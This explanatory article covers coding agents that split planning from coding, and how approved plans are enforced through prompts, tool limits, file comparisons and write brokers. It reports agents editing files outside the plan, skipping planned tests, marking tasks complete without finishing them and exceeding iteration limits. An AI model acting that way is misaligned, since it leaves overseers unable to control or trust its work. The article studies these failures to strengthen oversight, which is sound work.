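# Separating planning from coding in AI coding agents: whether an approved plan reduces deviations and errors

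## What it means to separate planning from coding

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read, edit and run code over many steps. Some coding agents split a job into two stages. A planner first studies the existing code and writes down which files to change, how to change them and which conventions to follow, without changing anything. Once a person or a checking step approves the plan, a coder carries it out and should do nothing else. The planner and the coder can be different models, or one model with two sets of instructions. The older design, the single-pass agent, explores, decides and edits in one session with no approved plan.

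The two-stage design is now common. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) note in *WAYPOINT* that three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, all offer it as a "plan mode". People adopt it hoping for fewer mistakes and fewer changes they didn't request. Testing whether it delivers either requires experiments that carefully define what counts as a mistake or an unwanted change.

### How a coding agent works

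Both designs run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's agent Codex. Software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. The recorded sequence of actions on one task is called a trajectory.

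The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts and tools, and it can allow or block each action. The model only produces text, so a file changes only when the harness carries out a request to change it. A harness can therefore limit a model to planning by withholding the editing tools.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent typically fixes failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, opens them, edits them and runs the tests again, using each result to decide the next step. A single-pass agent therefore gradually decides what to change as it works, often after making its first edits.

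### One request, two designs

In a small, hypothetical to-do app, the file model.py defines what a task is, and the file api.py lets other programs create and read tasks. A developer asks for tasks to have an optional due date that other programs can set and read.

A single-pass agent finds the task definition in model.py and adds the due-date field. It then edits api.py to accept and return due dates. When it tests the app with a task that has a due date, the app crashes because a helper function in utils.py cannot convert dates to text. The agent adds two lines to the helper. It also rewrites a clumsy function in the same file that formats people's names. The existing tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. The developer now has changes in three files and only a one-sentence request to compare them with.

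In the two-stage design, a planner reads the code first and writes this:

- Change model.py: add an optional due date to the task.
- Change api.py: accept a due date with a new task and return it with a stored one.
- Change test_api.py: add a test that creates a task with a due date and reads it back.
- Leave all other files alone.
- Convention: write dates as year-month-day, like the rest of the app.
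- Order: model, API, test.
- Check: the whole test suite passes.
- Excluded: reminders, sorting by date, tidying of existing code.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent whose planner fills in seven sections: goal, context, files to modify, new files, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. The sample plan in Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* names three files, the order of work, one risk (a limit on requests per second) and the tests that will verify the change. Felder and colleagues add a section for what is out of scope, along with a list of assumptions and the evidence for each. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which agents build operating systems, the plan's scope covers modules and symbols (individual named pieces of code) as well as files.

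According to *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a file's relevance to a task does not determine whether the coder should edit it. The coder may have to read a file to understand the task but should not edit it, while a test that nobody mentioned may have to change. A plan therefore benefits from listing the files to leave alone as well as the files to change. The paper gives files four roles: editable, inspect-only, required and protected. In the example, test_api.py is required, and utils.py is at most inspect-only.

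Suppose the developer approves the plan, and the coder then makes the same changes to model.py, api.py and utils.py as the single-pass agent did. The developer can now compare each change with the plan and identify it as planned or as a deviation.

| What happened | Relation to the plan | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New field in model.py | Listed | Planned edit |
| Due dates accepted and returned in api.py | Listed | Planned edit |
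| Two lines added to the helper in utils.py | Not listed, but due dates crash the app without them | Technically required edit |
| Name function rewritten in utils.py | Not listed, and no planned change depends on it | Out-of-scope edit |
| No new test in test_api.py | Listed, never done | Omission |

The last three rows are all deviations, meaning any departure from the plan, including a different method for a planned step. Only the rewritten name function is an out-of-scope edit, because nobody requested or planned it and no planned change requires it. A list of changed files would show utils.py only once, so a reviewer relying on it would have to accept or reject both edits in that file together.

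In practice, it can be hard to tell a required edit from an unnecessary one. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, undo each block of changed lines separately and rerun the tests. If a test fails, the block was needed. This method can misclassify a needed block if the tests don't cover it. In the example, no existing test creates a task with a due date, so no test would fail if the two-line fix in utils.py were undone, and the fix would look unnecessary. The planned test would have shown that the fix was needed, but the coder didn't write it. Because of this limitation, Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the real excess.

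Nothing in the example stopped the coder from opening utils.py, because the plan was advisory. The coder is told to follow an advisory plan but can break it. With an enforced plan, software outside the coder's control checks or imposes the plan's limits.

### Arguments for and against the split

The usual argument for the split is that it catches errors before any code exists. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that an agent that goes straight to coding can solve the wrong problem. If the developer in the example had wanted due dates on whole projects and not on single tasks, they would have seen the misunderstanding in the first line of the plan and could have corrected it with one sentence. After a single-pass run, they would have had to throw away finished code.

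The split should also give the coder a narrower job. According to *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), when one agent both plans and codes, its context (the text the model reads at every step) fills up with the code it has been editing, and its next step tends to be another small local change. A separate planner is free to propose structural changes, and the coder works from a cleaner context. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". If that is right, it makes sense to settle the direction in writing before execution starts.

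Finally, a plan gives reviewers a standard to check the code against. This argument depends least on the coder following the plan, because a reviewer can use the plan to find deviations it failed to prevent. It does require more of the reviewer, who has to compare the code with the plan.

A drawback of separating planning from coding is that the planner has less information than the coder will have. The planner in the example had read the code but never run it with a due date, so it could not have observed the crash. Felder and colleagues draw on a long line of research that treats plans as resources for action rather than scripts, because the details only become clear during the work. Eun and colleagues point out that a strictly enforced boundary can block a correct solution, while a boundary the agent may ignore loses its purpose. They list three options: forbid the crossing anyway, make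 the agent request an extension from a person or another agent, or let the agent revise the boundary and record its reasons. OpenDev can call the planner again when the coder runs into something unexpected. Anthropic tells engineers to update the written plan alongside any code that departs from it. However, more replanning means more interruptions, and a plan that changes to match the code is a weaker standard for judging that code.

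Detail can also go missing in the handoff. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, write the two stages as

p ~ M_P(p | x), c ~ M_C(c | x, p)

where x is the problem, p the plan, c the code, and M_P and M_C are the planner and the coder. The planner produces a plan from the problem, and the coder produces code from the problem and the plan. Nothing else crosses over. Wang and colleagues deliberately keep rejected alternatives and exploratory reasoning out of their plans. A coder working in a real project can reread the files, but it cannot recover why the planner ruled something out unless the plan records the reason. A single-pass agent has that history in its context, at least until the session grows so long that the harness replaces the early parts with a summary. The loss also depends on the product, because a coder that continues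 in the planner's own session keeps what the planner read.

Planning can itself introduce unwanted edits. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports a case from astropy, an astronomy library, in which the task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. An agent working directly solved it with a 24-line patch. In a second setup, a reviewer and a critic discussed the work. During planning, the reviewer raised a hypothetical about users who read such tables separately, and the critic did not challenge it. The agent then added a reading function, removed a stable setting, and failed the hidden tests. If a person had approved a plan containing those changes, comparing the edits with the plan would not have flagged them.

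Writing and reviewing a plan also takes time. Software practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they often hand small changes directly to an agent because planning slows them down. Anthropic advises skipping the plan if one sentence could describe the change. The due-date request is close to that threshold.

These are all hypotheses, and they lead to different predictions. If the supporters are right, two-stage agents should leave fewer out-of-scope edits and omissions than single-pass agents on the same tasks, and reviewers should catch a larger share of those that remain. If the critics are right, the gains should shrink or reverse when the plan is wrong or incomplete, and planning small tasks should take more effort than it saves.

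### History

The parts of this design come from different papers. *CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) treated a change to a whole project as a chain of dependent edits. A "seed" edit that alters what a function returns forces "derived" edits wherever other code calls that function, and the plan grows as the edits reveal new dependencies. Derived edits are a good model of what "technically required" means. *MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) assigned planning and coding to separate agents, and used others to recall similar problems and to debug. *Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a workflow called LPW, in which the model works through the plan on sample tests before coding and revises it if the answers are wrong. MapCoder and LPW both wrote new programs for self-contained problems, so they had no neighbouring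 files to disturb. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) traces the wider shift from planning as an outline before coding to planning as a way of controlling the agent.

### Three questions to keep apart

Asking whether a coding agent "did it right" combines three questions: whether the code works, whether the agent followed the plan, and whether it changed anything else. In the example, the due dates work and the existing tests pass, but the coder skipped the planned test and rewrote an unrelated function.

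A coder can also follow the plan and still deliver broken code. One that kept strictly to the plan's file list would have written the test, seen it fail, and left utils.py unchanged, so the app would crash on the first due date.

Each question needs its own measurement. Tests address the first, but only for the behavior they cover. The second is about plan compliance, or how closely the agent's actions match the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measures compliance from the agent's trajectories, separately from whether the agent solved the task. Its standard plan is a general routine (find the fault, reproduce it, patch it, validate the patch) that names no files, so an agent could follow it perfectly and still change far more of the project than the task required. The third question requires examining the individual changes, as Goel and colleagues do, though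 only for patches that have already passed the tests.

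## How an approved plan is enforced

An approved plan is only advisory on its own. Developers can enforce it in five main ways, from weakest to strongest: instruct the coder to follow the plan, give the coder only its own task and file list, remove some of the coder's tools, check afterwards whether the changed files match the declared ones, or block writes to files the plan doesn't list.

In the to-do example, the coder edited utils.py, which the plan didn't list, and never wrote the planned test. If it also changed api.py to return tasks sorted by date, which the plan excluded, most of these methods couldn't catch the error because the plan permitted edits to that file.

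| Method | Edits to utils.py (unlisted file) | No new test in test_api.py | Sorting added to api.py (permitted file) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Discourages | Discourages | Discourages |
| Only its own task and file list | Makes less likely | Discourages | Discourages |
| Fewer tools for the coder | Makes less likely | No effect | No effect |
| Comparing files afterwards | Reveals | Reveals | Misses |
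| Refusing undeclared writes | Prevents | Misses | Misses |

An instruction can allow the needed fix in utils.py and forbid the unneeded rewrite, because it can include an exception such as "unless a planned change requires it". The simplest forms of comparing files and refusing writes work on whole files, so they treat the two edits alike.

### Instructions and narrow tasks

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes enforcement by instruction alone. A few lines in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, tell Codex to use an "ExecPlan" for complex features, from design to implementation. A second file, PLANS.md, describes these plans in wording that OpenAI chose to guide the model to implement "precisely what a plan specifies". OpenAI did not train Codex on the term "ExecPlan", so enforcement depends entirely on the wording.

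Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, calls this enforcement by persuasion. Hartman says an agent follows a written rule only while the rule is in its context, stands out from competing instructions and is no harder to obey than to get around. That is one reason to repeat the plan at intervals during a long job. Persuasion can substantially improve an agent's behavior, but it can't make violations impossible.

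Giving the coder less to read makes some violations less likely. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026), the main agent starts a fresh executor for every task and gives it the task's text and a fixed paragraph limiting it to the files the task lists. The executor installs nothing, stops when in doubt, and writes down any problem it notices without fixing it. In the to-do example, the executor would have no reason to read the clumsy name function, so it would be less likely to rewrite it.

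The executor could still open utils.py, because the file list is only an instruction. It would also have less information about the project. If the planner left the date convention out of the task, the executor might write dates in the wrong format inside api.py, a file it may edit. Narrow tasks make the executor less likely to stray into other files but can make errors within a file more likely.

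### Plan mode and other limits on tools

Removing a tool prevents an agent from using it, regardless of the prompt. Commercial coding agents mostly apply this method to the planner, in their plan modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in plan mode reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Where available, a second model called the classifier reviews shell commands during planning. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user before running any command outside a built-in read-only set.

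When the user approves a plan, plan mode ends and the user chooses the mode that follows. With one option, the classifier reviews actions or, if it is unavailable, file edits are accepted automatically. With another, the user approves each edit individually. According to Anthropic's documentation, none of these modes uses the plan to set limits on the agent. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, which is a looser standard than a list of files, and automatic acceptance covers edits to almost everything in the working directory. Developers can add deny rules that apply in every mode, but they must write them separately from the plan. An optional setting lets the user clear the planning conversation on approval, so that the coder starts with only the written plan.

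The block on edits during planning may depend on how the user runs the product. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher reported that the editing tools were still available in plan mode. He found no enforcement beyond a short prompt and recurring reminders telling the model to use them only on the plan file. Ronacher normally grants Claude Code all permissions, and Anthropic's documentation still exempts such sessions from the block, so his findings may be compatible with the documentation. He also found that the plan was ordinary text with no fixed structure, so software would have had no reliable list of files to check later edits against.

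Codex works similarly. According to *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026), in plan mode the agent can read files, search the code and ask questions, but it doesn't modify files or run commands that change anything until the user approves the plan. Codexlog's unofficial guide *plan mode* attributes these limits to the prompt, and for sensitive work it recommends adding a read-only sandbox, which blocks writes whatever the model does. When the user accepts the plan, Codex switches to its default mode and implements it, according to a developer's note in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex source code.

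*Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes the same sequence for Google's terminal agent, which uses read-only tools during planning and then switches to a mode that can edit. The coding assistant Continue goes further and removes the built-in tools for editing files and running terminal commands. However, Continue's *What is Plan mode?* says that all external tools connected through MCP, a standard for connecting outside services to an agent, stay available, and some of those may be able to change things.

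These plan modes make the agent plan before it edits, but once the user approves the plan, the agent doesn't have to follow it unless the developer adds another control. Hartman calls this pattern front-loaded structure, meaning a carefully prepared plan followed by a build that the developer largely trusts.

Developers can also restrict the coder's tools. A coder without a shell can't run a formatter over the whole project, install packages or delete files by pattern. A coder that can't list directories has trouble finding files the plan doesn't name. In the to-do example, though, api.py would probably import the date helper from utils.py, so the coder could learn that file's name and edit it with its ordinary writing tool. Removing tools also doesn't prevent omissions, and a coder without a shell can't run the tests that would expose its mistakes.

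### Comparing changed files with declared files

A reviewer can more reliably check compliance with the plan by looking at the coder's changes than by reading the coder's instructions. Comparing the files the coder changed with those the plan declares reveals undeclared work (files changed but not declared) and missing work (files declared but not changed).

```
D = files that the approved plan declares
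before = snapshot(project)
run(coder, plan)
after = snapshot(project)
C = files created, edited or deleted between before and after

undeclared = C - D
missing = D - C

if undeclared or missing:
    stop, and show both lists to a reviewer
```

For the to-do app, the sets are:

- D = {model.py, api.py, test_api.py}
- C = {model.py, api.py, utils.py}
- C − D = {utils.py}
- D − C = {test_api.py}

The check finds the unlisted file and the missing test in a fraction of a second, without using a model. But it passes api.py, including the sorting, because that file is in both sets. It can also miss an omission. If the coder had added just a blank line to test_api.py, the file would have counted as changed and the check would not have reported the missing test.

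C has to come from the files themselves. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes a system in which ordinary code controls when one phase of work may end and the next begin. But its record of which files belong to which requirement depends on the coding agent running a command to declare each file it touches. Madatha acknowledges that this is an "honor-system component". If the agent fails to declare an edit, the record would still look clean. It also matters who runs the comparison. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the agent that assigns the tasks also checks the files and decides whether to stop.

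### Harness Handbook: a plan written as exact edits

*Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a read-only planner, a restricted coder and a comparison afterwards. The system modifies large agent harnesses, where the code behind one behavior may be spread over many files. An automatically generated handbook links each behavior to the code that implements it. The planner uses the handbook to find the places that may need to change, confirms them in the current code, and then writes an edit plan.

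Each entry in the plan names a file, an excerpt of its current code and the intended change, and it can also name a function or region. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, the change is an exact pair of old and new text. The planner also declares whether it is modifying, adding or removing something, and it declares a rename as one removal plus one addition. For the to-do app, an entry might look like this:

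```
file:    model.py
region:  class Task
old:     title: str
new:     title: str
         due_date: Optional[date] = None
action:  modify
```

A separate executor applies the plan. It can read and write files, replace text and search within a file, but it has no shell and can't list directories. It tries each replacement exactly as written and reads the target code only if that fails. It then verifies the files it touched and runs a syntax check if the developers have set one up. The system treats the difference between the old and new code as the record of what happened, and uses the planner's declarations only to check whether the execution followed the plan.

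The exact text pairs offer some protection against a wrong change inside a permitted file, because they leave the executor very little to decide. If the planned text for api.py doesn't sort the tasks, an executor that pastes it in won't add sorting. But the executor can still write to files freely, and a declaration such as "modify api.py" matches any modification of that file. The check that Wang and colleagues describe uses only these declarations. Comparing the changes with the text pairs would be stricter.

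This precision also moves most of the coding into the planning stage. The planner has to write the new code without running it, and the executor has no shell to run the tests in, so neither would have discovered that due dates crash the to-do app.

Wang and colleagues tested the plans but not the executed edits. They gave a planner 60 change requests, half for Codex and half for a smaller agent called Terminus-2, and had three models compare the plans written with and without the handbook. The judges preferred the handbook plans in 38.3% of comparisons on Codex and 45.6% on Terminus-2, preferred the plans without it in 28.3% and 26.7%, and scored the rest as ties. These results support the handbook as a planning aid, but they don't show whether the restricted executor reduces deviations.

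The same experiment shows how uncertain a list of files can be. On Codex, plans written with the handbook contained, on average, 69.7% of the files in Claude Opus 4.8's reference plans but only 49.8% of those in GPT-5.5's. The reference plans may themselves be wrong, but if planners differ this much about which files a request involves, D will often be wrong, and a strict check against it will flag correct work.

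### Refusing undeclared writes

The strongest method checks each write before it happens. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) requires each coding agent to declare its intended changes against an exact version of the project. The agent then sends its file operations to a trusted program, the broker, which makes only the changes that the declaration covers. Nikolaev designed the system to stop several agents from interfering with each other, but it can also hold a single agent to its declared scope.

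A declaration has two parts. Committed scope is what the agent is sure it will change. Contingent scope is what it may turn out to need. The agent can't write to contingent scope at first. When it tries, the system checks the new claim against the work of the other active agents and, if there is no conflict, moves the requested file or region into committed scope. In symbols, the agent may make a change m only if

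Covers(O_c, m) or [Promotable(O_q, m) and the new claim passes the check]

where O_c is the committed scope and O_q the contingent scope. A planner unsure about the date helper could have listed it as contingent, and the coder could then have made the fix without stopping. The check looks for conflicts with other agents, however, and doesn't establish whether an edit is necessary. For a single agent with no one to conflict with, listing utils.py as contingent would come close to permitting any edit there.

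The guarantee holds only if every write goes through the broker. When a coding product offers no way to intercept its tool calls, Nikolaev instead uses separate working copies, checks of the changes and a final check before merging. This is the comparison method again, which detects a bad write only after it has happened.

Nikolaev's second *Claim Plane* paper (2026) tested the design on 30 pairs of features from three Python projects. One model planned all the features once, and a smaller model coded them. Each pair was run three times under each of four arrangements. The arrangement that refused undeclared writes stopped 46 of its 90 runs. In 45 of these, the coder was trying to edit a file that the plan had declared, but outside the declared lines. Fifteen of those attempts were within ten lines of a declared region. The other run stopped because the coder tried to edit a file the plan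 had not declared.

Half of the pairs had no conflict between the two features, according to the benchmark's labels, so coordination should have mattered little for them. On these pairs, both features passed their tests and worked together in 40.0% of runs when the agents had no restrictions, but in only 11.1% when the system refused undeclared writes. The study covers only seven underlying tasks, and Nikolaev suggests that the way the system translated line numbers may have contributed to the drop. The result is still the clearest evidence here that strictly enforcing an incomplete plan can block working code.

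The 45 blocked edits also show a trade-off in how narrow the limits should be. A rule that checked only file names would have allowed all of them, along with any wrong change in the same files. Line-level limits can prevent some of those wrong changes, such as a rewritten function elsewhere in a permitted file, but they require the planner to predict exactly where the coder will work. They also can't stop the coder from writing incorrect code within the permitted lines.

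### Putting the process in ordinary code

A plan lists steps as well as files, and a coder can skip a step, do the steps out of order or report success too early. Several systems prevent this by taking control of the process away from the model.

Richardson's *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) calls its version the "coding agent sandwich". The top layer is an ordinary program that fetches the next task from the plan, calls the coding agent to implement it, pushes the result to the shared repository and repeats until no tasks remain. The agent is the middle layer, and ordinary tools such as test runners form the bottom layer. Richardson found that an agent told to carry out a whole plan sometimes stopped partway, which the loop prevents by continuing to fetch unfinished tasks. But the agent still marks its own tasks as complete, so it can skip part of a task without the loop detecting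 it.

Consort, Hartman's framework, controls more of the process. People first approve a specification and a list of tests, which the software then locks. After that, a person must replan to change the specification. A program moves the work through a fixed sequence: write a test, write code that passes it, tidy the code. The coder can't weaken a locked test or skip a human approval, and the program records success only when the tests pass on a copy of a real database.

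In the to-do example, Consort would have required the due-date test before the code, so the coder could not have left it out. Running that test would also have exposed the crash. Consort would probably have missed the sorting in api.py, because the agent can write any code that passes the tests, and a test that reads back one due date wouldn't check the order of a list. Consort's effect on code quality is unknown. Hartman presents the effect as a hypothesis and outlines an experiment to test it.

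*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) uses ordinary code mainly to improve the plan. The system extends Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for working from written specifications. Before each stage, a read-only step gathers evidence from the project. After each stage, the system checks the result, for example by testing whether the file paths in the plan exist. After coding, it runs the project's tests. These checks catch a plan that doesn't fit the project. The paper describes no rule that limits the coder to the plan's files.

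The evaluation covered 32 features in five projects, with automatic approval of every plan. A model rated the results from 1 to 5. Adding the checks to the full planning workflow raised the average rating from 3.51 to 3.66 and lengthened completed runs from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes. Agents that skipped the specification, plan and task list scored 3.46. People who compared a small sample of results without knowing which version produced them cast 19 votes for the version without checks, 8 for the version with them, and 33 for a tie. The evidence that these checks improve quality is therefore weak.

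*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and code more directly. Their agents translated parts of a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. Domain experts wrote the specification and the plan, which the agents could read but not change. A script also stopped the agents from starting a new group of files while three finished groups were waiting for human approval.

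The researchers ran the task fourteen times in three arrangements. In one, many agents translated files in parallel. In the other two, an author agent and a reviewer agent took turns in a loop. One loop ran in Claude Code, with limits on iterations written in the prompt. The other ran in CodeScribe, a program some of the researchers wrote, which enforced the limits in code. An iteration is one query to the model and the tool calls that follow.

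The prompt-limited loop often exceeded its iteration limit, in one case running 67 iterations against a limit of 30, while the code-limited loop never exceeded its limit. With Claude Opus 5, the code-limited loop cost about $1 per translated file, compared with $2.91 for the multi-agent workflow.

Most of that saving may come from using one loop instead of many agents that each had to read the same background material. One prompt-limited loop translated the same 15 files as the multi-agent workflow, with the same model, for about 40% of its cost. That run benefited from notes from an earlier run. A second prompt-limited run without such notes cost $1.88 per file. CodeScribe also managed the model's context and cached text differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much money the enforced limits saved.

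Hard limits can also waste effort. With a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, the code-limited loop finished only three files in each of two runs, at about $2 and 130 or more tool calls per file. Dhruv and colleagues attribute some of these calls to CodeScribe rejecting commands that the model then had to replace. The only prompt-limited run with Sonnet 5 also finished three files, at $1.12 and about 40 tool calls per file. This single run suggests that the benefit of strict limits depends on whether the model can work within them.

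### When the plan is wrong

Enforcement assumes that the plan is worth enforcing. The to-do plan was incomplete because it left out the fix in utils.py. The coder then has the three options that Eun and colleagues list: stop, ask for an amendment, or make the change and record the reason.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave a reason to expect such gaps in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She challenged the view, common in AI research at the time, that people act by carrying out plans. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right. The plan puts the canoeist in a good position, but it can't specify each stroke, because each stroke depends on the current at that moment. Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource while acting, but that plans don't determine what they do.

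In the Fortran translation, for example, one file defined four levels of numerical precision that have no direct equivalent in C++, and the specification didn't say how to translate them. Two of the three Opus 5 runs in CodeScribe defined proper C++ types. The third run and all three GPT-5.6 Sol runs used plain integers, and one of them copied the wrong integers. Every version passed every test because the rest of the translated code didn't use these definitions. Comparing the code with the plan wouldn't have revealed a problem either, because the plan left the choice to the coder.

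Suchman was writing about people, whose skill in the moment makes up for what the plan leaves out. Developers impose plans on coding agents partly because they don't trust the agent's judgment in the moment. She shows that a plan can't remove the need for that judgment, but her argument doesn't settle how much of it to leave to the coder. The three responses to a wrong plan each leave the coder a different amount.

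**Stopping** gives the coder the least discretion. The developer of the to-do app would receive a half-finished feature and a report of the crash. Abdo and Brom's executor works this way, and so did Claim Plane in the test where it ended 46 of 90 runs. Stopping suits changes that would be hard to undo, but it also makes a two-line fix fail over a small gap in the plan.

**Asking for an amendment** lets the work continue once someone agrees to the change. The coder would report the crash and request access to utils.py. This keeps the plan accurate, so the later review can still check the work against it, but it interrupts a person. Developers seem to need a procedure like this. Abdo and Brom had no rule for amending the task list during a round of work, but their agents added numbered amendments, and the researchers approved them.

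If the amendment only adds utils.py to D, the file comparison will no longer flag the rewrite of the name function, because that function is now in a permitted file. An amendment that names the date helper gives the reviewer a narrower standard for checking the changes.

**Deviating with a recorded reason** interrupts nobody. The coder would fix the helper and write down that due dates crashed without the fix. A reviewer could then compare the list of undeclared files with the reasons and look first at any change without one, such as the rewritten name function. The weakness is that the coder writes the reason after acting. Suchman observed that people can almost always describe their past actions as though they had followed a rational plan, and a language model can just as easily write a plausible reason for an unnecessary edit. A reason is safer if someone can test it, as the reviewer could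 here by undoing the fix and seeing whether the app crashes.

These responses can be combined. A planner can list likely extra changes in advance, as in Claim Plane's contingent scope. The coder can then make those changes and record why, ask about anything the planner didn't foresee, and stop at files that the plan protects. Nikolaev proposes something similar for the next version of Claim Plane. The system would classify an unexpected edit, for instance as a small local extension, an omission by the planner or an unauthorized change, then allow it, send the plan back for revision, ask a person or refuse. The 46 stopped runs would be the test cases.

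## Experiments on passing a plan from one model to another

Enforcing a plan is only worthwhile if the planner can write one that the coder can use. Researchers can test this without enforcing the plan. They give the same programming problems to different planner-coder pairs, run the resulting code against tests and compare the scores. Most of these experiments use short, self-contained problems, so they provide a lot of evidence about mistakes but very little about unwanted edits.

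### How the experiment works

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang and colleagues varied the planner and the coder independently. The coder received the original problem along with the plan, so it could in principle detect a wrong plan.

Wang and colleagues prompted each planner for a short numbered plan covering the data structures, the order of operations and the edge cases, with no code, alternative solutions or deliberation. Each planner wrote three plans per problem. The researchers kept all three regardless of quality and gave the same three to every coder, so that no coder scored higher because it received better plans. Each coder wrote one program per plan and could not run or repair it. The score, Pass@1, is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over the three plans. Each coder also attempted every problem without a plan.

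The test set combined 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, which each require a complete program, and 217 from Code2Bench, which each require a single function. The models ranged from a small one with 1.5 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. To keep the focus on the written plan, Wang and colleagues switched off the optional thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

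### The effect of splitting and the effect of a better planner

Models coded about as well from another model's plan as from their own. Wang and colleagues sorted 13 models into five groups, mostly by size, and tried every pairing of planner and coder within each group on both benchmarks. In 27 of the 44 pairings of two different models, the coder scored at least as high as it did with its own plan. In 9 of the 10 combinations of group and benchmark, the same planner was the best choice for every coder in the group.

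These figures compare one plan with another, though, and the case for splitting the work depends on comparing a plan with no plan. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53.71 with no plan, 50.67 with its own plan and 72.19 with GPT-5.6-Sol's. Splitting the work cost it 3.04 points, and replacing the planner then added 21.52. If S(P, C) is the score of coder C with planner P, and S(none, C) is its score with no plan, then

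S(P, C) − S(none, C) = [S(C, C) − S(none, C)] + [S(P, C) − S(C, C)]

The first bracket is the effect of splitting planning from coding, because the same model does all the work in both cases. The second is the effect of changing the planner. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the entire 18.48-point gain came from the better planner.

The table gives the scores needed to calculate the effect of splitting for all 13 models. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

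| Model | LiveCodeBench, no plan | LiveCodeBench, own plan | Code2Bench, no plan | Code2Bench, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.57 | 24.95 | 24.88 | 22.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.86 | 17.14 | 21.20 | 18.13 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.43 | 19.43 | 24.88 | 18.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.57 | 26.29 | 24.88 | 27.04 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.14 | 25.90 | 28.57 | 23.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.00 | 30.29 | 32.26 | 32.41 |
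| Gemma-3-12B | 25.71 | 25.14 | 28.57 | 25.19 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.57 | 29.52 | 30.41 | 28.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.43 | 31.62 | 29.49 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.29 | 27.62 | 30.88 | 27.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14 | 56.57 | 36.41 | 35.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.71 | 50.67 | 36.41 | 36.25 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71 | 66.86 | 36.87 | 41.17 |

Models scored higher with their own plan than with no plan in 9 of these 26 comparisons and lower in 17. The average change was a loss of 1.4 points. Both the count and the average are calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores, not reported in their paper. All nine gains came from Qwen3 models and GPT-5.6-Sol, while every Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek model lost points on both benchmarks. Elsewhere in the study, Qwen3.5-27B also gained slightly on both benchmarks when working from its own plans. Including those results would make the count 11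 of 28.

Some of the gaps are tiny, and three of the 26 are smaller than one problem. The table is therefore better evidence that splitting brings no general benefit than that it does harm. Results were similar for borrowed plans from the same group. Of the 44, 16 beat the coder's score with no plan, one tied and 27 fell short.

The experiment's rules probably contributed to the losses. With thinking switched off and deliberation forbidden, a planner had to choose an approach almost immediately, and the coder then built on it. A bad choice could still hurt the coder's results even though the coder also had the original problem. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 65.71 on LiveCodeBench with no plan but 60.00 with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

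Switching off thinking also limits what can be concluded from the 72.19, because another model's plan may add much less when thinking is on. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's LiveCodeBench score as 56.8 without thinking, and 89.8 and 93.5 at two levels of thinking. The test conditions differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. Still, thinking raised the score by at least 33 points, far more than GPT-5.6-Sol's plan did.

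*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from an independent experiment on 19 models, including some that do reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The experiment used 83 programming contest problems, each with an expert's written explanation of the solution. On average, the models solved 23.2% of the problems with no plan, 23.1% with their own plan and 37.7% with the expert's. The expert's plan helped all 19 models. The models' own plans helped eight, hurt ten and left one unchanged, with effects ranging from a gain of 16.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to a loss of 9.6 for GPT-OSS-120B.

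### A large planner with a small coder

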